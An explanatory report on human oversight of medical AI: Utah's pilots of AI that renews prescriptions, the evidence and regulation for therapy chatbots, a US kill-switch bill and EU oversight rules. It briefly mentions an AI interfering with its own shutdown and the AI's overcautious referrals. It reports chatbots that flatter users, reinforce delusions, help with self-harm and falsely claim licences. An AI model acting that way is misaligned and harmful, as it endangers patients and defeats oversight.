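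The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to suspend individual users, stop the system from producing output and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to act after certain incidents, such as an AI system interfering with its own shutdown or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The software in an insulin pump or a defibrillator is very unlikely to exceed the computing threshold.

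The bill could still affect patients whose care depends on a large general-purpose model. If the government ordered a company to shut the model down, a medical chatbot built on it might stop mid-conversation. The department would have to consider requiring more gradual measures, such as slowing the model or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The company would have to notify users where practicable, but the bill doesn't require anyone to arrange care for patients who lose a service.

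Clinics would need to arrange a kill switch themselves. The lawyer Nikki Bhargava told TechTarget that some businesses already ask AI suppliers for shutdown powers in their contracts. A clinic could also ask for a tested backup, immediate notice of any shutdown and a list of unfinished cases. It would need enough clinicians to take over those cases.

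## What has Utah learned from letting AI renew prescriptions?

Utah has learned that the decisions of Doctronic's AI system on repeat prescriptions usually match those of the company's own physicians. The state doesn't know whether patients would be safe without those physicians, because a physician still appears to check every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The pilot is worth studying anyway because its contract details how Doctronic could remove human review in stages, and the state has published both the contract and letters from the pilot's critics.

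### Which rules did the state set aside?

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the state's regulatory sandbox, but it can set a rule aside only if the agency that enforces it agrees. The Office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed a contract in October 2025, though it is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Doctronic's prescription renewal service began in December, and the state announced it on January 6, 2026.

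The Division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, including practising without a licence, as long as the AI only renews prescriptions under the agreed plan. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. That protection covers only clinicians who have no direct contact with the patient, which gives the named prescriber a reason to avoid such contact.

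Patients can still sue if a renewal harms them. But the contract excuses the AI from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic must log every decision for review, although the contract doesn't guarantee patients access to the log. A patient who wants to know why the AI renewed a drug might therefore have to rely on the company's willingness to explain.

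The original list of 192 drugs includes treatments for common conditions such as high blood pressure, as well as contraceptives, blood thinners and two drugs for Alzheimer's disease. It excludes controlled substances and injections. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a dose. Patients who take an Alzheimer's drug may be unable to consent or to describe their symptoms reliably, but the contract has no separate procedure for them.

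### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Doctronic's plan, which forms Schedule B of the contract, describes these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose, and matches the name to the patient.
3. The AI checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, it refers the case to a physician.
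4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it causes side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then recommends renewal or refers the patient to a physician.
6. An approved renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI system. The pharmacist can send it to a Doctronic physician instead of filling it.

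The company charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. Patients can renew each drug only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician, in person or by video.

If the AI can't identify the patient or read the label, the plan gives the patient an email address for technical support. Referral to a physician would have been the safer default, since a patient with a worn label may have only two tablets left.

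### What patients are told and how they reach a physician

Before the AI discusses a prescription, Doctronic must give patients its name and contact details and tell them they are dealing with generative AI. It must also explain exactly how it will use and share their data, and how they can complain to the state. Patients must acknowledge all this before continuing. Under Schedule B, they also receive notice of the program and consent to take part.

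The required disclosures don't include whether a physician will check the renewal, which is probably what many patients most want to know. Whether one does could change between a patient's first renewal and the next. The disclosures also leave out how often physicians have disagreed with the AI.

The option of human review is stronger. Patients can ask for a physician's review at any point, and the plan requires Doctronic to make this option clear throughout the process. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, patients don't have to give a reason for asking, and those in any active pilot can have a free video consultation with a physician at any hour. This is better than the right to go elsewhere, which the Cicero Institute's bill would give patients of fully autonomous services.

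Doctronic has a financial reason to make its free physician consultations less prominent. It earns $4 from a renewal, and a free consultation probably costs it far more, since it normally charges $39 for a video visit. This is hard to reconcile with the Office's claim that it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients. The contract requires Doctronic to track patients' requests for a physician from the second phase onwards, and a sudden fall in those requests would be a warning sign.

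### How does physician review shrink?

Part 3C of Schedule B has three phases. In phase one, physicians review every decision in advance for the first 250 patients, and in phase two they review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000. In phase three they review only 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of referred cases and a yearly review of performance and clinical outcomes.

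Other accounts describe a less strict second phase than the contract, which requires a review of all 1,000 patients' renewals. Becker's reported that the AI would act alone within a class of drugs once physicians had reviewed 250 prescriptions in that class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians check 10% of cases in the second phase.

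The Office has since changed the test for leaving phase one. Each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the Office must approve the move. This is an improvement because hundreds of straightforward renewals of blood pressure pills can no longer end the advance review of blood thinners. It also means that if a patient takes two drugs from different groups, a physician could check one renewal in advance but not the other, which makes the missing disclosure more important.

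The original contract requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI but doesn't specify how often they must agree before review can be reduced. It also sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two, so a patient who collects a 90-day supply could take an unsuitable drug for weeks before a physician looks at the case.

The numbers are also small for detecting rare harm. If physicians checked 250 independent renewals and found no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Monthly sampling gives individual patients weaker protection. If, hypothetically, the AI issued 1,000 renewals in a month and two were dangerous, a random 5% sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 19% chance. Sampling can reveal that the AI is getting worse in general, but most patients with a bad renewal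 would have to rely on the pharmacist or notice the problem themselves.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

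The table converts these percentages into numbers for 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI referred the patient, and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI referred the patient, and the physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

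The 22 renewals that neither physician accepted weren't necessarily dangerous. A physician might have wanted a recent blood test before agreeing. But in phases two and three, renewals like these would go to the pharmacy before any physician saw them.

The agreement rate rose from 91% to 97% after the second review, but that review could only raise it, because the second physician looked just at cases that the first had questioned. If second physicians had also rechecked the 655 approved renewals, they might have questioned some of those.

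Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal based on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might not have known anything was missing. Automation bias could also have raised the agreement rate.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. Physicians differ, so nobody should expect 100% agreement, but agreement doesn't measure whether patients stay well. If a physician and the AI both renew a blood pressure drug that is making someone faint, the pilot counts that as agreement. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, told the board that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It opposes removing advance review until independent evidence shows that the system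 is safe and effective.

Better evidence would come from tracking patients' health after AI renewals and comparing it with that of people who renew in the usual way. After about three months, the Office reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, since it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Outside testers had found potential security weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

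The results may also come from a more cautious system than the one patients eventually use. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The Office, however, welcomes overcaution in a new system, according to its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If Doctronic loosens the criteria, physicians should measure their agreement with the system again, because some of the 87 referrals would become renewals and the old agreement rate wouldn't cover them.

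### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

In a letter of April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose members include physicians and physician assistants, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after patients could use it. It argued that at every refill a clinician must reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

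The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that practising specialists had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that patients were already getting the normal standard of care because a physician approved every renewal in phase one. They offered the board a chance to examine the results and comment on future proposals, and later set up a joint working group with it.

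The state's answer addresses the immediate danger but not the board's main objection. If the pilot goes well, physicians will stop reviewing renewals in advance, so their review can't be a reason to think the later phases are safe.

The board compares the AI with a careful physician who reassesses the patient at every refill. But according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a covering clinician in an ordinary practice often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, usually based on the pharmacy's own records. An AI that asks about side effects every time might do better than a hurried clinician, and it is certainly better than running out of a drug because nobody answered the refill request.

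However, even a hurried clinician can use an expiring prescription to get a patient into the office. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* warns that patients could lose this prompt for preventive care. A man who renews his cholesterol tablets by phone for a year may miss the visit when someone would have noticed his high blood sugar. The limit on renewals without a visit reduces this risk, but less so for drugs with a higher limit.

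### Missing records and riskier drugs

Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but it doesn't reliably show recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, or a specialist's note that the patient should stop taking the drug. The Office acknowledges in its May memo that this gap matters most in treating long-term illness, the kind of care Doctronic handles, because the right decision often depends on what has changed since the last visit.

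The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record or arrange a free video visit before any renewal. It rejected this because, by one estimate, about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular doctor. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept the visit, and ask those who decline why. That respects patients' choices, but it leaves the AI with the least information about people who may not have seen a doctor for years.

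One of the memo's reasons for this choice is that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That exclusion is less complete than the memo suggests. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors adjust according to blood tests, and metformin, a diabetes drug. The memo itself gives kidney tests for people on metformin as an example of what a full record could add.

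The Office did propose tighter rules for particular drugs after members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for instance, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned surgery, and any worrying answer would send the patient to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. The Office also wanted to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list of drugs the AI can renew. Flecainide has since come off the list, as has butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

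The same memo objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped some claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Patients had a right to sue under the state's contract, but the terms suggested they had almost nothing to gain by suing. The Office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. The Office now says that its agreements prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and require them to carry malpractice insurance or cover claims themselves.

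### Does federal law allow it?

Utah's waiver binds only Utah, and Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh raised two federal objections in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. First, they argue that Doctronic's system is probably a medical device, so it would typically need FDA authorisation before patients could use it, even in a pilot. Gerke says in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* that the system doesn't appear to have had that review.

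Their second objection is that federal law requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise a refill, and Gerke reads that phrase as meaning a human clinician. Dispensing a drug without that authorisation could count as misbranding, which can carry civil or criminal penalties, as the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* explains.

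The Office replies that every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. This is convincing in phase one, when a physician examines each case, but much less so once the AI sends renewals by itself, because the named physician may never see them. A patient reading the label could easily assume that this physician had made the decision. The Office also says that the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged, but its contract with Doctronic suspends discipline for acting as the named prescriber.

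The objections may have little practical effect unless the FDA acts. Utah's program went ahead without FDA action, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Declining to intervene doesn't involve testing the system, so patients can't infer from it whether the system is accurate.

### Legion Health's stricter terms

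Utah's agreement with Legion Health covers a narrower group of patients and sets stricter conditions. Legion's AI can renew maintenance drugs for mental illness, such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance. Patients must be stable, have a psychiatrist and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Patients go straight to a human clinician if they ask for one or show signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

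Legion's AI must also reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. Doctronic's early agreement rate of 91% would fail the first test, and even 97% would fall slightly short.

The difference is hard to justify for patients who take the same drug. Doctronic's list includes sertraline, fluoxetine and other common antidepressants, so a person with depression might be able to use either service. Doctronic's contract requires referral for general reasons, such as complex cases or conflicting information, but unlike Legion's terms, it doesn't list suicidal thoughts or mania. Utah could fix this by applying Legion's conditions to every antidepressant renewal, whichever company handles it.

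A third company, Nolla Health, may do more than renew prescriptions. Its AI began prescribing acne treatments for adults on October 5, 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The table compares the three companies' terms.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI can do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Start eight acne treatments for the skin |
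| Review before the pharmacy | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Required agreement | No figure in the original contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

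Nolla's lower pass mark makes some sense because a bad acne cream usually causes redness or peeling, while a bad renewal of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. Nolla's terms also reflect the dispute over Doctronic. The company met the licensing board before launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. If a serious failure occurs in this type of pilot, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription. This fallback is sensible because patients can still get treatment while investigators look for the cause.

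### Where does the pilot stand in December 2026?

The latest reports don't indicate that Doctronic has started issuing renewals without advance review. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), published by the Hungarian news site Origo in October, still described a physician approving every recommendation before it reached a pharmacy. HealthDay reported in November that the state had kept the program and dropped two drugs, but didn't mention a move to phase two.

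Doctronic's original 12-month term ended in October. The Office can extend it but has said an extension isn't automatic. HealthDay doesn't explain the terms on which the program continued.

The Office had started an independent review by the middle of the year, which addresses an early criticism that it had planned none. The review's results would be more informative than the company's figures, especially if the reviewers see patients' full medical records and judge some cases without knowing what the AI recommended. Coverage in October and November doesn't report any findings. The Office must also report to the state legislature on its pilots by November 30 each year.

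Utah has kept approving pilots in the meantime. August AI can test refills for long-term conditions, Expect Fitness can test pelvic floor therapy, and the state's slides for the licensing board mention about 40 more proposals. Nolla needs only 100 patients and the regulators' approval before its AI can send prescriptions to pharmacies unchecked. The first Utah patients to receive a drug that no physician approved in advance might therefore get a new acne treatment rather than a renewal.

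## Can a chatbot give psychotherapy without a therapist's supervision?

Chatbots already offer something close to psychotherapy to anyone with a phone, usually without supervision. But in the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot, staff read every message, so its good results don't show that the software is safe without supervision. By late September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI product for a mental health condition, and at least three American states forbid companies from offering AI as a substitute for a licensed therapist.

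### Why is conversation a special case?

A person can stop a chatbot by closing the app. They don't need a technician, as they would to turn off an implanted defibrillator's shocks, and they won't run short of insulin, as they could after stopping an insulin pump. But therapy works by changing what people think and want, so it could also change whether they want to stop.

Suppose a man with depression believes that all his friends dislike him. A therapist would question the belief, but a chatbot that agreed with him would strengthen it, and he might keep coming back because he felt understood. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the military psychiatrist Anthony Becker warned the committee in November 2025 that language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which is known as sycophancy. They also answer impossible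 questions with great confidence.

Brain stimulators that adjust mood raise a similar difficulty, but a clinician can limit the current to a safe range. A chatbot can produce an unlimited number of different replies, and National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) concludes that nobody can guarantee such a product's safety. Renewing an antidepressant prescription, as Legion Health's AI does in Utah, is a much narrower task than psychotherapy.

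### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a generative AI chatbot from Dartmouth College. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the work, told the FDA's committee that early versions, trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or useless replies. The team then had experts write the training material by hand, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

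In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to use the chatbot, Therabot, or join a waiting list. Those with Therabot could start a conversation at any time or answer its prompts about how they felt.

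Therabot users' depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot users did better than people on the waiting list on all three.

The 51% fall in depressive symptoms is larger than the chatbot's own effect, because some people get better without treatment. If symptoms had also fallen by, say, 20% among people on the waiting list, Therabot could account for only the remaining 31 points. Expecting help can also make people feel better. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that placebo responses are high in behavioural health, so trials in that field typically give the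 comparison group a sham or another active treatment.

A more recent trial shows how large this effect can be. Motivista is a prescription app for symptoms of schizophrenia such as low motivation, and it doesn't use generative AI. Click Therapeutics' *FDA Clears Motivista (CT-155), the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Schizophrenia Symptoms* (2026) reports that patients using Motivista improved by 6.8 points over 16 weeks, while patients using a control app improved by 4.2. Without the control app, researchers might have credited Motivista with all 6.8 points. Schizophrenia is a different illness, so these results don't show Therabot's true effect, but they are a good reason to test therapy chatbots against something better than a waiting list.

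A waiting list is still a realistic comparison for somebody who can't find a therapist. The amount of supervision Therabot had is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use it unsupervised. A program looked for signs of crisis in the conversations and offered users ways to get help. Staff also monitored every message in near real time, assessed the risk themselves when necessary and stepped in clinically, so Therabot had a human on the loop throughout.

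The trial can't show what would have happened to those users without the staff. It would help to know how often staff found a crisis that the program had missed. According to Dartmouth, the trial's researchers warn that generative AI can become dangerous to people in a mental health crisis if no clinician oversees it.

### Missed crises and dependence

Even if all 210 participants had used Therabot and none had come to serious harm, the true rate could have been as high as about 1.4%, at 95% confidence. A popular app has far more users, so even a much lower rate could mean many injuries or deaths.

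Most evidence of harm concerns general-purpose chatbots. The researchers Agnew and Ong told the committee that language models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance, including help with self-harm. In their research, responses were particularly unsafe when users wrote about delusions or suicide. They also found that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. A chatbot that psychologists have trained and tested may do better, but many people in distress use general-purpose ones.

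The evidence on dependence is weaker. Becker described patients who had wanted more contact with other people but formed relationships with AI tools that undermined that aim. These are one clinician's observations, so they can't show how common the problem is. Heavy use is also hard to interpret. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the committee that people soon stop using most digital mental health tools, and that generative AI might keep them engaged without helping them get better. A woman who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night could be working hard on her recovery or avoiding her friends. Her symptoms and social life would be better measures of her progress than the hours she spends.

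Makers often respond to this risk by reminding users that they are talking to software. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders alone can't overcome automation bias and that regulators may have to limit what such systems do.

### What did the FDA's advisers recommend?

The FDA asked its committee to consider a hypothetical patient with major depression who has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software. In the scenario, a doctor prescribes a chatbot for the patient to use at home. The FDA then asked about versions with less and less human involvement, and about younger patients.

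| Proposed use | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access, but testing should begin with clinician oversight |
| Over the counter, for people who already have a diagnosis | Conceivable for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Much riskier, because current AI can't reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts |
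| The same, for several conditions | The highest risk, requiring a very high standard of evidence |
| For anyone aged 21 or under | Continuous clinician oversight if prescribed; strong discomfort with over-the-counter or autonomous use |

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted a clinician involved before the patient's first conversation with the chatbot. The clinician should look for physical causes of the symptoms, such as a metabolic condition, and agree on a plan with the patient in case the symptoms get worse. Developers could add a button that connects the patient to further help with a single tap. The prescriber should also be able to see how the patient is using the chatbot.

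On consent, the committee mainly discussed what the label should say. It should make clear that the chatbot isn't a human therapist, warn against overuse, and explain the chatbot's purpose and limits, how researchers tested it, what happens to the patient's data and how to get help in a crisis. A prescriber could go through these points and check that the patient understood them. Someone who bought the chatbot over the counter would have only the label, so the riskier versions would also have the weakest safeguards for consent.

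### What has the FDA allowed since?

None of the 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices on September 29, 2026 was for a generative AI product that treats a mental health condition, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker from the maker of a mental health app. The agency has, however, cleared a patient-facing language model for another purpose. Manatt Health reports that UpDoc announced clearance in June for software that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medication within limits a clinician sets.

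Some patients can nevertheless get AI therapy through an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data. In August 2026 the FDA admitted Unpacked, a service from the London company Limbic, according to MedTech Dive. Its AI voice agent phones people with anxiety or depression and conducts cognitive behavioural therapy. Limbic says clinicians review session content, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over the treatment. The service was due to start on August 27 for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people.

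The FDA's TEMPO pilot accepts only devices for use alongside clinician-supervised treatment, so it won't show whether a chatbot can work alone. The agency's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* says the FDA may agree not to enforce its informed-consent regulations for a participating company. Patients still have to give "enhanced consent". According to Mondaq's *ACCESS Unlocked Part 2*, this means they are told that the device is part of a pilot and that the FDA will receive certain data. They also need to know how soon a clinician would see an alert.

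Most mental health apps avoid FDA review because their makers sell them as wellness products. Moen explains that under guidance the agency revised in January 2026, such an app may offer to help with stress but not to treat an anxiety disorder. Two apps could therefore have the same conversation with the same anxious person, and only one would count as a regulated device.

Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, told the committee that it repeatedly informs users that Ash can't diagnose them and that they also need professional care. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed such warnings. She added that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis, while the app remains a wellness product.

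### State limits on AI therapy

Illinois has one of the strictest laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025. Only a licensed professional may provide therapy under the Act, and a company can't use AI to provide it instead. According to the American Medical Association, the law also forbids licensed therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions.

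An Illinois therapist may still use AI for administrative and supporting work, such as preparing records and therapy notes. AI may also draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. If the therapist records or transcribes a session for the AI to use, the therapist must give the client written notice and obtain consent. The law doesn't apply to physicians, so a psychiatrist apparently has more freedom to use AI than a psychologist.

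The Illinois law also restricts AI that a therapist supervises. Even a therapist who monitored every session closely probably couldn't offer a service like Unpacked there, because the AI itself talks to the patient.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, mainly restricts companies. They may not provide an AI system whose service would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it, claim that their AI can give such care, or present an avatar as a therapist. It is less clear what either state could do about a general-purpose chatbot that never calls itself a therapist but discusses a user's panic attacks at length.

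Other states have copied parts of this approach. Colorado and Maine adopted limits on therapists in 2026 that closely resemble those in Illinois, and Colorado also stopped insurers from paying for psychotherapy by AI. Vermont bars companies from offering mental health services unless a professional provides them, but exempts studies overseen by a research ethics or privacy board. It also lets professionals prescribe or recommend software that is a medical device if they review and approve the services. Vermont's version seems better designed because it allows research that could show whether the ban is still necessary.

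Utah permits mental health chatbots if they disclose that they aren't human, protect users' personal information and follow limits on advertising. Six of the eight chatbot laws that states passed in the first half of 2026 require operators to detect signs of self-harm or other crises and respond, for instance by referring the user to the 988 crisis line.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania used an older law, its Medical Practice Act, to sue Character Technologies, alleging that one of the company's chatbots had posed as a psychiatrist and made up a licence number. No court had ruled on the claim when Manatt Health described it in July.

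### Does a ban protect people or leave them without help?

Supporters of a ban can argue that patients are badly placed to judge a chatbot's advice. They may not know what good therapy looks like, and illness can distort their judgement. A person who is becoming manic may welcome replies that encourage a reckless plan. Licensing gives patients some protection against bad human therapists, who can lose the right to practise, but an app can reach thousands of people before anyone notices a problem.

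The opposing argument is that many of these people have no therapist to go to. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes Jacobson's estimate that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety per available provider. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute told the FDA's committee that self-guided digital tools work for untreated people with mild to moderate symptoms, and that those getting no other care benefit most. Her review only partly supports using generative AI, because it covered digital tools in general and many of the studies compared them with waiting lists or other inactive controls.

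A ban on therapy products may also push people towards worse alternatives. If Illinois removes a chatbot that psychologists built for depression, its users can still open a general-purpose one, which may have weaker safeguards. The research presented to the committee supports this objection, because it suggests that general-purpose models didn't handle crises well.

The case for a ban is strongest for children, people with severe depression and people whom no clinician has assessed. It is weaker for an adult with mild depression who has seen a doctor, can't get therapy and would use a chatbot with staff on call. Illinois denies that person both the supervised and the unsupervised service, though there is little evidence that going without is safer.

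Wider access could still leave poorer patients with second-rate care. The committee worried that underserved groups would get chatbots while everyone else saw a human therapist. States could reduce that risk by requiring companies to report results separately for different groups of patients, and by keeping chatbot users on the waiting list for a therapist.

### What if a user in danger refuses a human?

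A one-tap button helps only patients who are willing to press it. The patient in the FDA's scenario had already refused human therapy, and people who refuse it may be among the most likely to use a chatbot. If one of them describes a plan for suicide and then refuses to speak to anybody, the software needs a response that doesn't depend on the patient's agreement.

When patients sign up, the service should tell them that a clinician may read their messages if the software detects danger, and in what circumstances it would contact someone without their permission. Patients should give a phone number, their location and the name of someone they trust. Some will dislike this because privacy is part of a chatbot's appeal. But a service that doesn't know where its users are can't send anyone to help them, so an anonymous app shouldn't offer to treat people at high risk.

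When the software detects possible danger, a clinician should read the conversation within minutes. The user can refuse to talk to the clinician, but the clinician should still be able to read messages that the user agreed to share in an emergency. A user who has suicidal thoughts but no plan, and who can discuss those thoughts clearly, should generally be able to refuse a call. The service could offer a text line or a message to a friend instead, and the clinician could check again the next day. If the user seems likely to act soon, the clinician should contact emergency services or a person the user trusts, despite the refusal. The clinician should tell them only what they need to know, and should normally let the user know about the contact.

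Software shouldn't make that last decision alone, because most of its alarms may be false. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 of an app's 10,000 users are in immediate danger during one week. A program that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others would raise 244 alarms, only 45 of them real. Sending the police each time would mean 199 unnecessary visits, and users would soon learn to hide their thoughts. A clinician who spent ten minutes on each alarm could review them all in about 41 hours, although somebody would have to be on duty for all 168 hours of the week. The program would still miss five people in danger, and the Therabot team read everything because of such misses.

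The chatbot also needs a safe way to respond while the clinician is deciding what to do. Ending the conversation would leave the user alone when they may be in danger, and continuing an ordinary therapy exercise would ignore that danger. The chatbot could stop the therapy, switch to short replies that clinicians wrote in advance, keep offering contact with a human and say truthfully whether one is reading. If the user closes the app, the clinician should telephone them. The user is entitled to end the treatment this way, but closing the app isn't evidence that the danger has passed.

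## Which laws require a human who can intervene?

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest requirement for a human who can intervene, but it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and legislators may still narrow it. American federal law has no such general requirement. The FDA leaves some software unregulated because a professional can check its reasoning. For the rest, it decides device by device whether a human must be nearby. Competing American bills would either strengthen clinicians' power to reject AI or let AI practise without them.

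### What must the overseer be able to do?

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems. AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before it goes on sale, which is the case for most software that diagnoses or treats. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

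- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect, so a skin cancer program could probably keep discharging patients by itself as long as somebody at the hospital could monitor it, reverse a discharge and switch it off. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, a requirement the Act doesn't extend to diagnoses.

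These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Some flexibility is unavoidable because nobody can reverse a defibrillator's shock or an insulin dose already in the body. But this flexibility leaves a lot to interpretation. For a negative result from IDx-DR, "correctly interpret" could mean knowing when the patient is due back, or judging whether the result fits the photographs, which few primary care doctors could do.

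### Who has to provide the oversight?

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that makes the system and the organisation that uses it. The maker must build in controls where technically feasible, or identify measures for the user to carry out, or both. Its instructions must describe those measures and state how accurate the system is, including for particular groups of patients when appropriate. Under Article 26, the hospital or clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a stop button is of little use if the only person on duty isn't allowed to press it.

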